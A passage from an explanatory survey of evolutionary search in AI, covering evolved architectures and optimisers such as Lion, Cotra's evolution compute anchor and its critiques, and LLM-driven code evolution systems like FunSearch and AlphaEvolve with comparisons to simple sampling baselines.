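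Random search works better in some cases than in others. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) examined a collection in which researchers had already measured every architecture. The best of 2,000 random tries averaged 93.66% accuracy, compared with 94.18% for the best architecture in the collection. Closing that gap would remove about 8% of the remaining errors. Real and colleagues had included random search in their comparison, so the later work doesn't refute their result, but it does mean that an evolved network's accuracy can't be credited to evolution without such a comparison.

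Evolved architectures haven't become the standard as of 2026. The leading language models rely on the transformer, which people designed. Real and colleagues' algorithm is still used as a component of larger systems. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) compares it with random search on six tasks. Evolution did better on two image-like tasks and a chess task, and random search did better on the other three, which included language and fluid flow.

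### AutoML-Zero

Architecture search still relied on training methods that people had invented. *AutoML-Zero* (2020) reports an attempt to evolve the learning algorithm as well. The candidates were short programs made of basic mathematical operations, and the initial population could consist of empty programs. Each program's score measured how well it learned a set of small tasks.

In the first experiment, randomly generated "teacher" networks labelled the data. Evolution found programs that built a neural network and trained it by gradient descent, although nobody had supplied gradient descent as an operation. The second experiment used pairs of image categories and a larger set of operations, to reduce the influence of known algorithms. The third began with an existing algorithm, which evolution adapted to the task. When the task called for faster learning, evolution produced step sizes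 that shrank over time. When the program was likely to memorise its examples, evolution added noise similar to dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training.

AutoML-Zero showed that blind search can discover gradient descent, which suggests that gradient methods are not extremely rare among programs. But the people who chose the operations and tasks already knew what a learning algorithm looked like, and the tasks were tiny. The search mostly rediscovered techniques already in use. As of 2026, it has mainly influenced later searches for programs rather than how engineers ordinarily train networks.

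### Lion

One of those later searches, at Google, produced an algorithm with practical uses. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) describes the search for a better optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the parameters. The usual optimiser is Adam or its variant AdamW. For every parameter, Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, and uses the average of the square to adjust the step size.

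The search didn't start from nothing. As *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) summarises it, evolution began with a known program and sometimes restarted from a good one. The procedure skipped faulty or redundant programs without fully testing them, passed promising ones through a series of harder tests, and then simplified the winners. The result was Lion, short for "evolved sign momentum". *Grams* (2024) gives its rule, shown here with the usual term that gently shrinks the weights:

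u = sign(β₁m + (1 − β₁)g)

w ← w − η(u + λw)

m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g

Here w is a parameter, g is its current gradient, m is the running average of past gradients, η is the step size, and λ sets the amount of shrinking. The constants β₁ and β₂ are between 0 and 1. The sign function gives +1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones, so apart from the shrinking, every parameter moves by the same amount, however large its gradient.

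Suppose β₁ is 0.9, β₂ is 0.99, m is 0.2, and the new gradient is −3. The first line gives the sign of 0.18 − 0.3, which is −1, so the parameter increases by η. The running average falls only to 0.168 and stays positive. An unusual gradient can therefore change the direction of Lion's update without erasing the earlier trend from the average.

Lion needs less memory than Adam because it keeps one running average instead of two. For a model with a billion parameters, stored at four bytes each, this saves four gigabytes. In Google's tests, Lion reduced computation by a factor of up to 2.3 compared with Adam on image-generating diffusion models, and did about as well or better on language models. Google's paper also lists cases where the improvement was small or not statistically significant. Google has also used Lion to train the model that predicts clicks on its search ads, which is better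 evidence of usefulness than a benchmark score.

*Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) reports a later evolutionary search that found an optimiser which uses the sign of the gradient, as Lion does, but keeps some of Adam's adjustments. The paper presents this as independent support for Lion's approach. The support is modest, because the search used training runs of only 500 steps, and a rule that learns quickly at first may not be the best for long runs.

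That difference has also mattered for other optimisers. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that many alternatives beat AdamW in short runs on a small language model, but AdamW narrowed the gap with some of the leaders as training continued. Lion improved with larger batches of data, as its discoverers had reported, but another optimiser, AdEMAMix, did best in the longer runs.

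At the largest scale, Lion's main competition now comes from optimisers that people designed. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained models with several billion parameters on trillions of words and word fragments. They found that two such optimisers, SOAP and Muon, consistently beat AdamW, but they did not test Lion. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls Muon the first serious challenger to AdamW in nearly a decade and lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the large language models trained with it. Researchers still include Lion in some comparisons, but it has not replaced AdamW as the default.

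## How much search evolution did, and what trained models add, 2020 to 2026

By 2020, models trained by gradient descent were useful enough that people were asking how much more computation they would need to reach human level. Since nobody knew how to build a human-level system, some researchers asked how much computation it had taken to evolve the human brain.

### Cotra's evolution anchor

Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) tried to estimate the computation needed to train a transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI, a research organisation, summarises her method as treating the brain as a proof of concept. The amount of computation that "trained" the brain should be enough to train a general intelligence. There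 is no single obvious way to define that amount, so Cotra considered several.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median estimate, FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | One brain's computation up to age 32, raised about a thousandfold | 10^27 |
| Neural network | A network somewhat more powerful than a brain, with feedback about every half minute, nine hours or year | 10^31, 3 × 10^34 or 10^38 |
| Genome | A network as powerful, with only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 |
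| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 |

The evolution anchor assumes that human methods are about as efficient as natural selection. Cotra multiplied three rough numbers to get it:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP.

The first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which Cotra rounded down. The other two numbers describe nematodes, tiny worms that number between 10^20 and 10^22 today. The best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses (connections between neurons), and Cotra assumed each worm performs 10,000 operations a second. Today's seven billion humans, at 10^15 FLOP/s each, together perform almost as many operations as the worms, but the human population has been this large for only a tiny fraction of evolutionary time. She therefore used a worm to represent the average ancestor.

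Shulman and Bostrom had instead given the speed a computer would need to repeat evolution in one year. Spread over the 3.15 × 10^7 seconds in a year, Cotra's total is about 3 × 10^33 FLOP/s, a third of the lowest figure their inputs give. The agreement is partly luck, because Cotra in effect assumed fewer neurons but more computation for each. The best-studied nematode species has 302 neurons, which implies a total of about 3 × 10^23 neurons at 33 FLOP/s each, while Shulman and Bostrom's lowest case has 10^25 neurons at one FLOP/s each.

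Cotra spent less time on this anchor than on any other, and she thought it was probably too high, because natural selection did not choose population sizes to save computation and an animal's survival is a noisy measure of how good its brain is. She did not adjust the figure, partly because it might also omit something, such as the evolution of whatever came before neurons. She thought there was about a 90% chance that this much computation or less would be enough, given the algorithms of 2020 and suitable training data.

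### Corrections in both directions

Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collected other people's corrections and added their own estimates.

| Change to the estimate | Total, FLOP |
| --- | --- |
| Add the cost of a simple simulated environment | still about 10^41 |
| Convert the Sun's energy into computation at the physical limit of efficiency | 10^45 |
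| Allow for the possibility that Earth was lucky | up to 10^47 |
| Simulate the whole Earth, molecule by molecule | 10^60 |
| Convert energy at the efficiency of a human brain | 6 × 10^40 |
| Convert energy at the efficiency of a human body | 2 × 10^40 |

The last two rows are Ahuja and Schmidt's own. They worked on the project part-time for two months, so the close match with Cotra's figure is only mildly reassuring.

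The environment could matter a great deal. The simple one in the first row, a single small world for 10^21 worms, adds around 10^28 or 10^29 FLOP, which is negligible next to 10^41. If the surroundings got as much computation as the brains, there would be 10,000 operations a second per worm to simulate everything it touches, smells and eats. Whether that is enough depends on how realistic the world has to be, which nobody knows. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about fifteen hours trying to work out the least detailed world that could produce intelligence, and gave up.

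They also point out that critics often confuse what evolution took with what people would need to imitate it. The molecular simulation answers only the second question, and only for someone who thinks individual molecules matter to the result.

### Watts and operations

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). In one of its invented dialogues, set in 2006, a character estimates that all brains before modern humans performed a total of about 10^43 operations. Yudkowsky replies that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy too differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that people miss this because they know much less about how brains compute than about how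 bodies burn food.

One reply is that the anchor was meant only as a soft upper bound, which is how Ahuja and Schmidt describe it, on the assumption that human methods are at least as efficient as natural selection. This avoids the watt problem, because one could try to build a mind by using 10^41 operations to run evolution again, whereas the 20-watt figure comes with no such method.

 

But the bound holds only if the rerun would work, which again assumes a suitable environment and no extraordinary luck. Yudkowsky made a similar point about Cotra's other anchors, which assume that the kind of network she describes can reach human level at all.

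Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) offers some evidence on the wider dispute. It reviews the forecast Cotra built from her anchors, which put transformative AI around 2050. Alexander finds that she was close on spending and chip prices but badly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. Effective computation, which counts better algorithms as extra computation, grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold that she and a later forecaster had expected. Yudkowsky had been right that 2050 looked too late, although the new paradigm he thought might replace deep learning had not appeared.

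None of this tests the evolution anchor. Cotra gave it a weight of only 10%, and Alexander notes that her forecast hardly changes if one drops the extreme anchors. (He gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, which is not Cotra's figure.)

### What selection can write into a genome

Evolution's computation stored very little information in the genome. In a 2003 textbook, the physicist David MacKay calculated how fast selection can add information to a genome of G bits. In his model, a genome's score is its number of correct bits, as in the 100-bit example, and in each generation the population doubles and the worse half dies.

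Without sexual reproduction, every child is a copy of one parent with a few mutations, and the population gains at most about one correct bit per generation. This is roughly because keeping one child out of two is a yes-or-no choice, which carries one bit.

With sex, the gain can be on the order of √G bits. If a genome has 10,000 bits that vary independently, and half are correct on average, the number of correct bits has a standard deviation of √(10,000 × ½ × ½), or 50. Keeping the better half of the population raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 40 bits. The survivors vary less than the original population, and crossover restores only part of the variation, so MacKay's formula gives a sustained gain of about 31 bits. Crossover helps because it can combine correct bits from different ancestors in one child, which lets selection act on many positions at once.

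These are ceilings, because the model uses that very easy landscape and nothing in it dies by accident.

The human genome has about 3.1 billion bases. Each base is one of four chemical letters and takes two bits to record, so the genome holds at most 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. Suppose our ancestors had one generation a year for 600 million years. Selection could have added 75 megabytes of information at one bit per generation. At MacKay's rate for sexual species, it could have filled the genome in about 200,000 generations. In this idealised model, the size of a sexual species' genome therefore limits the information it can hold more tightly than the speed of selection does.

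Random guessing can't have supplied much of that information. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. With 10^40 random guesses, one could expect to find a particular string of about 133 bits. Useful information beyond that had to build up gradually, as EQU did in the Avida experiment.

Dividing Cotra's 10^41 operations by the 6.2 billion bits the genome can hold gives about 10^31 operations per bit. Evolution was probably extremely wasteful, but this ratio doesn't show how much an engineer could save, because testing whether one change to a brain is an improvement may take a great deal of computation even though the answer is only a yes or a no.

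### The genomic bottleneck

In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador pointed out that the genome could list only a tiny fraction of a brain's connections. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons with perhaps 1,000 connections each. Identifying one neuron takes 37 bits, so a full list of the connections would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits, about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. The genome must therefore hold compact rules for growing a brain. Zador called this constraint the genomic bottleneck.

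Many animals can do remarkable things soon after birth, and he argued that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. He thought the bottleneck may even help, because rules short enough to pass through it have to capture something general. His group later tested the idea on artificial networks, using small networks to generate the weights of much larger ones. The large networks performed well before any further training, although the small ones held far less information.

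With her genome anchor, Cotra considered whether engineers could exploit the same compression. The anchor assumes a network that has only 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, one for each byte of the genome by her count, but performs 10^16 operations a second. Cotra was sceptical. Such a network would perform millions of operations per parameter at each step, compared with between 1 and 100 in ordinary networks. To design it, engineers would have to understand how genes build a brain or find something equally good by other means. It was also unclear whether gradient descent could search the possible growth rules, since a small change to one rule can alter connections all over the brain.

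The size of the genome is also a poor guide to what it builds. Mice have about as many bases as people do.

### Training, or the design of a learner

If the genome holds rules for building a brain that then learns, evolution may be the wrong analogy for training. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued this in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). He compared the genome to the code for a learning algorithm, and a person's lifetime to the training run. On this view, natural selection was an outer loop that searched for the code, a job that researchers now do by thinking and experimenting. Byrnes doubted that anyone would build human-level AI by automating that outer loop.

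Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called pretraining a kind of "crappy evolution" in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He meant that pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text, gives the model a built-in starting point like the one animals get from their genes. A newborn zebra, for example, can run within minutes, which it can't have learned by trial and error.

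Pretraining partly resembles both learning within a lifetime and evolution. Children learn whichever language they hear, so the genome can't specify vocabulary and grammar in any detail, and a model learns these in pretraining as a child does while growing up. But pretraining also starts from random weights, which no animal does, and it produces a model that can learn new tasks from a few examples. People's ability to learn that quickly presumably owes a lot to evolution.

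The choice makes an enormous difference to the estimate. In a report for Coefficient Giving, Joseph Carlsmith put the human brain at between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s. Over a lifetime of a billion seconds, that comes to between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP, compared with 10^41 for evolution. Cotra thought the lifetime figure was too low to use unadjusted, in part because babies may be born with expectations about faces, objects and language that a new network has to learn.

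If Byrnes is right, the hard part is finding the learning algorithm, and the computation in one lifetime doesn't include that search. Evolving the algorithm would take a lot of computation because every candidate has to learn before anyone can score it. At 10^24 FLOP per simulated lifetime, 5 × 10^26 FLOP would be enough for 500 candidates. The search that found AmoebaNet tested 20,000 candidates, and it only rearranged parts that people had designed.

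### What selection can learn in a reasonable time

Selection makes progress on some problems and not on others, and these totals don't explain why. In work published in full in 2009, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant treated evolution as a restricted kind of learning. In his model, an organism computes a function that maps its circumstances to a response. For instance, the chemicals present might determine whether it makes a certain protein. An ideal function gives the best response in every case. In each generation, selection compares a limited number of mutants by how often their responses match the ideal, without any information about which responses were wrong.

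Valiant called a class of functions evolvable if this process reliably gets close to the ideal within a polynomial number of generations, using a population of polynomial size. He proved that some simple classes, such as rules of the form "respond if chemicals A, C and F are all present", are evolvable under suitable conditions. Parity functions, which depend on whether an odd number of certain inputs are present, are not evolvable.

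An example with two inputs shows why. Suppose an organism should respond only when exactly one of A and B is present, and all four combinations are equally common. An organism that responds whenever A is present, regardless of B, is right half the time. The same is true of one that responds whenever B is present and one that never responds. Partial knowledge of the rule therefore gives no advantage, much as in the needle-in-a-haystack problem. By contrast, a learner that sees individual examples with the right answers can quickly work out even a large parity function by solving a set of equations.

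In Valiant's framework, learning algorithms can do everything evolution can and some things it can't. This supports the evolutionary argument if human intelligence arose by the kind of process he describes, which nobody has shown. His theorems also concern how difficulty grows with the size of a problem, and they don't give the number of generations needed to evolve a brain.

### Is human-like behaviour too hard to learn?

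Iris van Rooij and colleagues are much more pessimistic. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), they conclude that building human-like cognition by learning from data is intractable, and that systems which seem to have it are at best decoys. They imagine an engineer who can use any machine learning method and draw as many perfect examples of human behaviour as she likes. She must produce, in a feasible time, a program of limited length that behaves like a person noticeably more often than it would by chance. They prove that a method able to do this in general could also solve NP-hard problems, which most computer scientists believe no efficient method can solve.

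Michael Guerzhoy replied later that year that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof covers methods that work for every pattern of situations and behaviours its definitions permit, but human behaviour is one particular pattern, presumably a highly structured one. He argued that to close the gap, a proof would have to define "human-like" precisely and take account of the kinds of pattern that a given learning method favours.

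Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the strong conclusion. Proofs of this type often have little bearing on the cases people care about. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved decades ago that finding weights that fit a set of examples is NP-hard in general, even for a network of three neurons, but engineers now train networks with billions of weights. The no-free-lunch theorem has a similar limitation.

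Human evolution isn't a direct counterexample to the proof, because selection had to solve only one case and may have been lucky.

### Real training runs

As of September 2025, the largest published estimate for a training run was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4. The evolution anchor is about 2 × 10^14 times larger. Cotra estimates that all the nervous systems alive at one time perform 10^25 FLOP/s, and at that rate training Grok 4 took as much computation as 50 seconds of evolution. Later models may well have used more, but even a run a hundred times larger would be twelve orders of magnitude below the anchor. But training Grok 4 did use about 500 times the computation that Cotra estimates for a human lifetime.

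In 2020 Cotra made the same comparison for AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II. Training it took less computation than evolution performed in a second. She reasoned that if researchers were only as efficient as natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons.

The argument is much stronger now. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete by the time a skilled person would need. The length at which an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeds half the time was at least 16 hours, about the longest that METR's tests can reliably measure. Natural selection produced nothing that could do such work until it had used nearly all of its 10^41 operations. The evolution anchor is therefore far too high as an estimate of the computation needed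 for these particular abilities.

These models learn from text written by people with evolved brains, so their training doesn't show that engineers have repeated evolution's work with less computation. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, trained on 300 billion tokens (words and pieces of words). At about a word a second, people would take about 2 × 10^11 seconds to type that much text. At 10^15 operations a second, their brains would perform about 2 × 10^26 operations in that time, hundreds of times more than GPT-3's training used. This estimate excludes the thought and experience behind the words. Nobody has trained a comparable model without data produced by people, so the amount of computation that would take remains unknown.

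For the same reason, the models are poor evidence about how lucky evolution was, since they are built on the results of any luck it had. They also do not support the recipe version of the evolutionary argument, since gradient descent produced most of their abilities. They do support the version that relies on human engineers, who have found a way to reproduce many evolved abilities on existing computers.

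Whether any current system is human-level is disputed, and Alexander still describes general AI as not yet invented. Much of the dispute is about learning. Cotra estimated that GPT-3 was trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text, while a person becomes fluent in a small part of one lifetime. She expected that if training any ability took as much computation as evolution did, it would be one like learning from so little data, which natural selection could test only over whole lives.

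## Language models as the source of mutations, 2023 to 2026

Genetic programming stalled on long programs largely because a random change to working code usually breaks it. Friedberg's search through machine code had done worse than guessing. A language model trained on a lot of code can make coordinated changes, such as adding a random restart to a search and adjusting the rest of the program to fit. Since 2023, researchers have used such models to write the mutations in evolutionary algorithms, a method known as LLM-driven code evolution (LLM stands for large language model).

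Most programs changed by a language model run, though the share depends on the task. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) describes a ShinkaEvolve search in which about 60 of 75 attempts produced a program that could be scored. In machine learning competitions, where a program must handle unfamiliar data files, first versions almost never ran, so the researchers let the model debug them.

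A model can also make several coordinated changes at once. On a landscape where only completed blocks of bits count, this would be like filling in a whole block with one mutation. But a call to a language model takes far more computation than flipping a bit. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, say that these searches can often explore thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates than standard local search.

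### FunSearch and the cap set problem

In 2023, Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch and tried it on the cap set problem. A cap set is a collection of n-digit strings, made up of the digits 0, 1 and 2, in which no three different strings add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. For n = 2, the strings 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set. The problem is to find the largest cap set for each n.

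FunSearch evolves a short function that gives every string a priority. *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025) explains that a fixed program then adds strings in order of priority and skips any that would complete a forbidden triple. The score is the size of the resulting set. A function that prefers strings without a 2 produces a cap set of 2^n strings, which is 256 for n = 8. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) reports that the record for n = 8 had been 496 and that FunSearch reached 512.

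The evolved functions were short enough to read, and the researchers noticed symmetries in them. They restricted the search to solutions with those symmetries and quickly found much larger structures. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), this step produced the largest improvement in 20 years to the lower bound on how fast the largest cap sets grow with n. *X-evolve* (2025), a later method that builds on the same symmetry, reports a lower bound of 2.2203^n. The proven upper bound is 2.756^n.

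FunSearch's developers also tried other methods of finding the structures they used to build large cap sets. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) reports that a genetic algorithm with random mutations, a solver for logical constraints, and a different language model all failed to find the same ones. This suggests that the original model contributed a lot, although the alternatives might have done better with more tuning. Later models may have seen the record-breaking program in their training data, so their success on this problem is weak evidence of discovery.

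### How AlphaEvolve works

FunSearch changed one function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a small model. Google DeepMind's next system can change hundreds of lines across a whole file and needs only thousands of samples, because it uses stronger models and gives them more information. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the procedure:

1. Mark the code. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the result. The first version can be very crude.
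2. Build a prompt. The system draws a parent program from its database, along with other earlier programs and their scores. The user can add instructions, equations or research papers.
3. Edit. A language model reads the prompt and returns a list of changes, each giving the lines to find and the lines to put in their place. The 2025 version used Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick suggestions and Gemini 2.0 Pro for fewer, better ones.
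4. Score. The system runs the new program on easy tests first and continues only if the results are promising. One evaluation can use around 100 hours of computing.
5. Store. The program and its scores go into the database, which borrows from MAP-Elites and from methods that keep several separate populations.

In most of the mathematical work, the evolved program is a search method. It receives the best solution found so far and a time limit, such as 1,000 seconds, and its score is the quality of the best solution it finds in that time. A call to a language model takes much more computation than testing one candidate solution, but a single call can produce a program that tests millions of them. Programs that make large improvements to poor solutions tend to score highest early in a run, and programs that refine good solutions tend to score highest later.

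Novikov and colleagues tested the parts of AlphaEvolve by removing or limiting them one at a time on two problems, matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. In the version without evolution, the model received the same starting program every time. Other versions left out the extra context in the prompt, used only a small model, or allowed changes to only one function. All did worse than the full system, and the result without evolution supports the use of selection on these two problems. But the paper shows the results only as curves averaged over three runs, and Google DeepMind tested its own product.

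### Forty-eight multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns multiplying two 4×4 matrices (square tables of numbers). The ordinary method uses 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 matrix whose entries are 2×2 blocks, so using his method both on the blocks and within them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

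AlphaEvolve started from a standard program that uses gradient descent to search for methods of multiplying matrices. Over 15 mutations, it changed the optimiser, added several kinds of noise, and added a penalty that pushed the numbers in the method towards whole and half values. The evolved program then used gradient descent to find a method with 48 multiplications for matrices of complex numbers.

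Novikov and colleagues call this the first improvement on Strassen in this setting in 56 years. Whether it came first depends on which methods count. An earlier DeepMind system had found a method with 47 multiplications, but only for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. For ordinary numbers, Shmuel Winograd had published a method in 1968 that also uses 48. It relies on the identity

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂.

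Each of the 16 entries in the resulting matrix is a sum of four products, which can be computed with two multiplications of the form (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁), or 32 in all. Expanding this form also produces the terms x₁x₂ and y₁y₂, which must be subtracted. The x₁x₂ terms depend only on a row of the first matrix, and the y₁y₂ terms only on a column of the second, so computing them once for each row and column takes 16 more multiplications, for a total of 48.

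The identity requires x₂y₂ to equal y₂x₂, which is true of numbers but generally false of matrices, so Winograd's method, unlike AlphaEvolve's, can't be applied to blocks. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed but could not be applied repeatedly. Their claim is correct for methods that can be applied repeatedly. Applied five times to matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, the new method uses about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

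Dumas and Pernet (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, converted AlphaEvolve's 4×4 result into a method that uses only rational numbers, and *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) refines that method further. AlphaEvolve also improved the best known multiplication count for 13 other matrix sizes, but for 3×3 matrices it only matched the existing record of 23.

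### Sixty-seven mathematical problems

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems, and report that it matched the best known solution on about 75% and beat it on about 20%. Georgiev and three colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, then tested it on a larger set of 67 problems and published the failures as well. The system again found the best known solution in most cases and a better one in several. One of the four, Adam Zsolt Wagner, had also helped to develop AlphaEvolve, so the test was not fully independent.

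Anyone can check a published construction, so readers can accept these results without trusting the system. One result concerns Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. The problem is to make them as small as possible. In a three-dimensional grid with p points on each side, AlphaEvolve found sets of size p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 for every prime p that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points. Two other Google systems produced a general proof and a version of it that software checked. The improvement over earlier sets was small because an earlier formula already had the same two leading terms.

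The mathematicians' knowledge strongly affected the results. In the related Nikodym problem, the goal was to leave as many points as possible out of a set in a grid of q² points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve left out on the order of q log q points. When the researchers told it that a construction leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible, it immediately found much better sets and eventually matched that figure. For q of about 10,000, ignoring constant factors, that means leaving out about a million points instead of roughly 90,000. Georgiev and colleagues report that subject experts always got much better results with AlphaEvolve than other users did.

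They conclude that AlphaEvolve is best at finding constructions that were within reach of current mathematics but would have taken people a long time to find. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new ideas. Its practical advantage is that setting up a problem usually took at most a few hours.

### Ramsey numbers

The Ramsey number R(4, 20) is the smallest number of people that guarantees either four who all know one another or twenty who are all strangers. A network of 236 people with neither group would prove that R(4, 20) is at least 237. Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2026), in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, used AlphaEvolve to find such networks and improved nine lower bounds. Five bounds rose by one and the other four by three to six. The bound for R(4, 20) rose from 234 to 237.

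Each evolved program produced two networks. If the first was valid, the program scored points equal to that network's size, doubled if the size equalled the record and quadrupled if it beat the record. The second network was larger and might still break the rules, but it added up to half a point if it broke them rarely. Programs therefore earned credit for coming close to a larger valid network.

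A program that worked for one Ramsey number did not seem to work for others. Many of the programs started from algebraic networks, in some cases the same ones earlier researchers had used. For the two smallest cases, the language model recalled the known answer. Nagda and colleagues published the nine networks, so others can check the new bounds.

One of these bounds was a record when AlphaEvolve set it, but it was far from the best that established methods could do. In August 2026, *Ramsey number R(4,20) ≥ 252* (Yu, 2026) raised it by another 15. Yu arranged 251 points in a circle, connected those at certain distances, and chose the distances using a pattern from number theory and a conventional random search. The main check takes about 1.5 seconds on a desktop computer.

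In October, *Lower bounds for Ramsey numbers* (Cremer, 2026) improved two other bounds with the help of OpenAI's coding agent, which wrote and ran the search programs. Cremer also gave GPT-6 Pro a one-sentence request to improve the bound on R(8, 10), and three separate sessions produced valid improvements. Nagda and colleagues had written that it was unclear whether prompting a model directly could find such structures, and in this case it could. This is not a fair comparison with AlphaEvolve, because Cremer used newer models and worked on different targets. His own search programs also used forms of mutation and crossover, adapted from the winning entry in a programming competition.

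### Google's own figures

The results from inside Google are harder to check. Its data centres have to assign jobs to machines without using up one resource, such as memory, while another stands idle. AlphaEvolve found a rule that gives each available machine the score

−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

where c is the fraction of the machine's free processing capacity that the job needs and m is the fraction of its free memory. If a job needs half of each, the score is −3. If it needs 10% of the processing capacity and 80% of the memory, the score is about −9, so the scheduler prefers the first machine.

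Novikov and colleagues report that this rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, measured after the company adopted it everywhere. They also report that an important calculation used to train Gemini became 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. These measurements are better evidence than a simulation because they come from systems in use, but they were reported by the company that makes AlphaEvolve, and outsiders can't repeat them.

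The same is true of a report the company published in May 2026, a year after the launch. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists a 30% reduction in errors in detecting genetic variants, achieved by improving a program that corrects DNA sequencing errors. It also lists an increase from 14% to over 88% in how often a model finds workable solutions for an electricity grid. According to the report, the logistics company FM Logistic improved its routes by 10.4%. Some customers endorse the results by name. But the report is a collection of successes, and gives no figures for how many projects failed or how well other methods would have done with the same effort.

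### Simple sampling at the same budget

None of these successes shows that evolution was necessary. In February 2026, Gideoni and colleagues published a direct test comparing evolutionary systems with two much simpler methods.

The first, independent sampling, runs a language model many times on the same prompt and keeps the best program. The second, sequential sampling, generates programs in batches. The prompt for each new batch includes a few randomly chosen programs from the previous batch that ran, along with their results. Both methods use scores only to choose the final program, not to choose parents.

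Each method used Gemini 2.5 models on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, with a budget of $20 per problem. For each problem, $20 paid for 2,000 programs from independent sampling, 1,200 from sequential sampling, or 500 to 800 generations of ShinkaEvolve. The prompts contained little expert knowledge.

| Tasks | Limit per task | Evolutionary system | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
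| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 mathematical problems | $20 | ShinkaEvolve | better on 2, equal on 2 | better on 4, equal on 2 |
| 10 machine learning competitions | 24 hours | AIDE | better on 2 | better on 6 |
| 10 optimisation problems | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | better on 8 | better on 8 |

The simple methods were therefore competitive overall, but sequential sampling did better than independent sampling. Independent sampling lost to the evolutionary system on five of the nine mathematical problems and eight of the ten competitions. Sequential sampling was at least as good as the evolutionary system on most tasks in every row. It also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four of the nine mathematical problems, probably with a much smaller budget.

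Rewriting the problem sometimes improved results more than changing the search method. On one problem, where lower values are better, AlphaEvolve had improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three methods in the study matched it. When the researchers rewrote the problem to allow a wider class of functions, all three reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large. Prompts also mattered on a circle-packing problem, where ShinkaEvolve found its best known result in all three runs with its usual expert hints, but in only one of three without them.

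The study has several limits. ShinkaEvolve ran only once on each mathematical problem, so luck could have affected individual results. Google doesn't publish AlphaEvolve's code, so the researchers couldn't run it under the same conditions. The budgets were normal for this research but small compared with what a company might spend. For the kissing number in 11 dimensions, none of the three methods got above 438, while AlphaEvolve reached 593. The researchers don't seem to have been biased against ShinkaEvolve, since one of them works at Sakana AI, which developed it, and they adjusted some of its settings to help it.

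Gideoni and colleagues expect their conclusion to hold at larger budgets. They cite a later paper by George Tsoukalas and colleagues, who spent hundreds of dollars per experiment and found a very simple system competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving open mathematical statements. However, when Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve's parts, they found that removing evolution made the results worse.

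### How much selection adds

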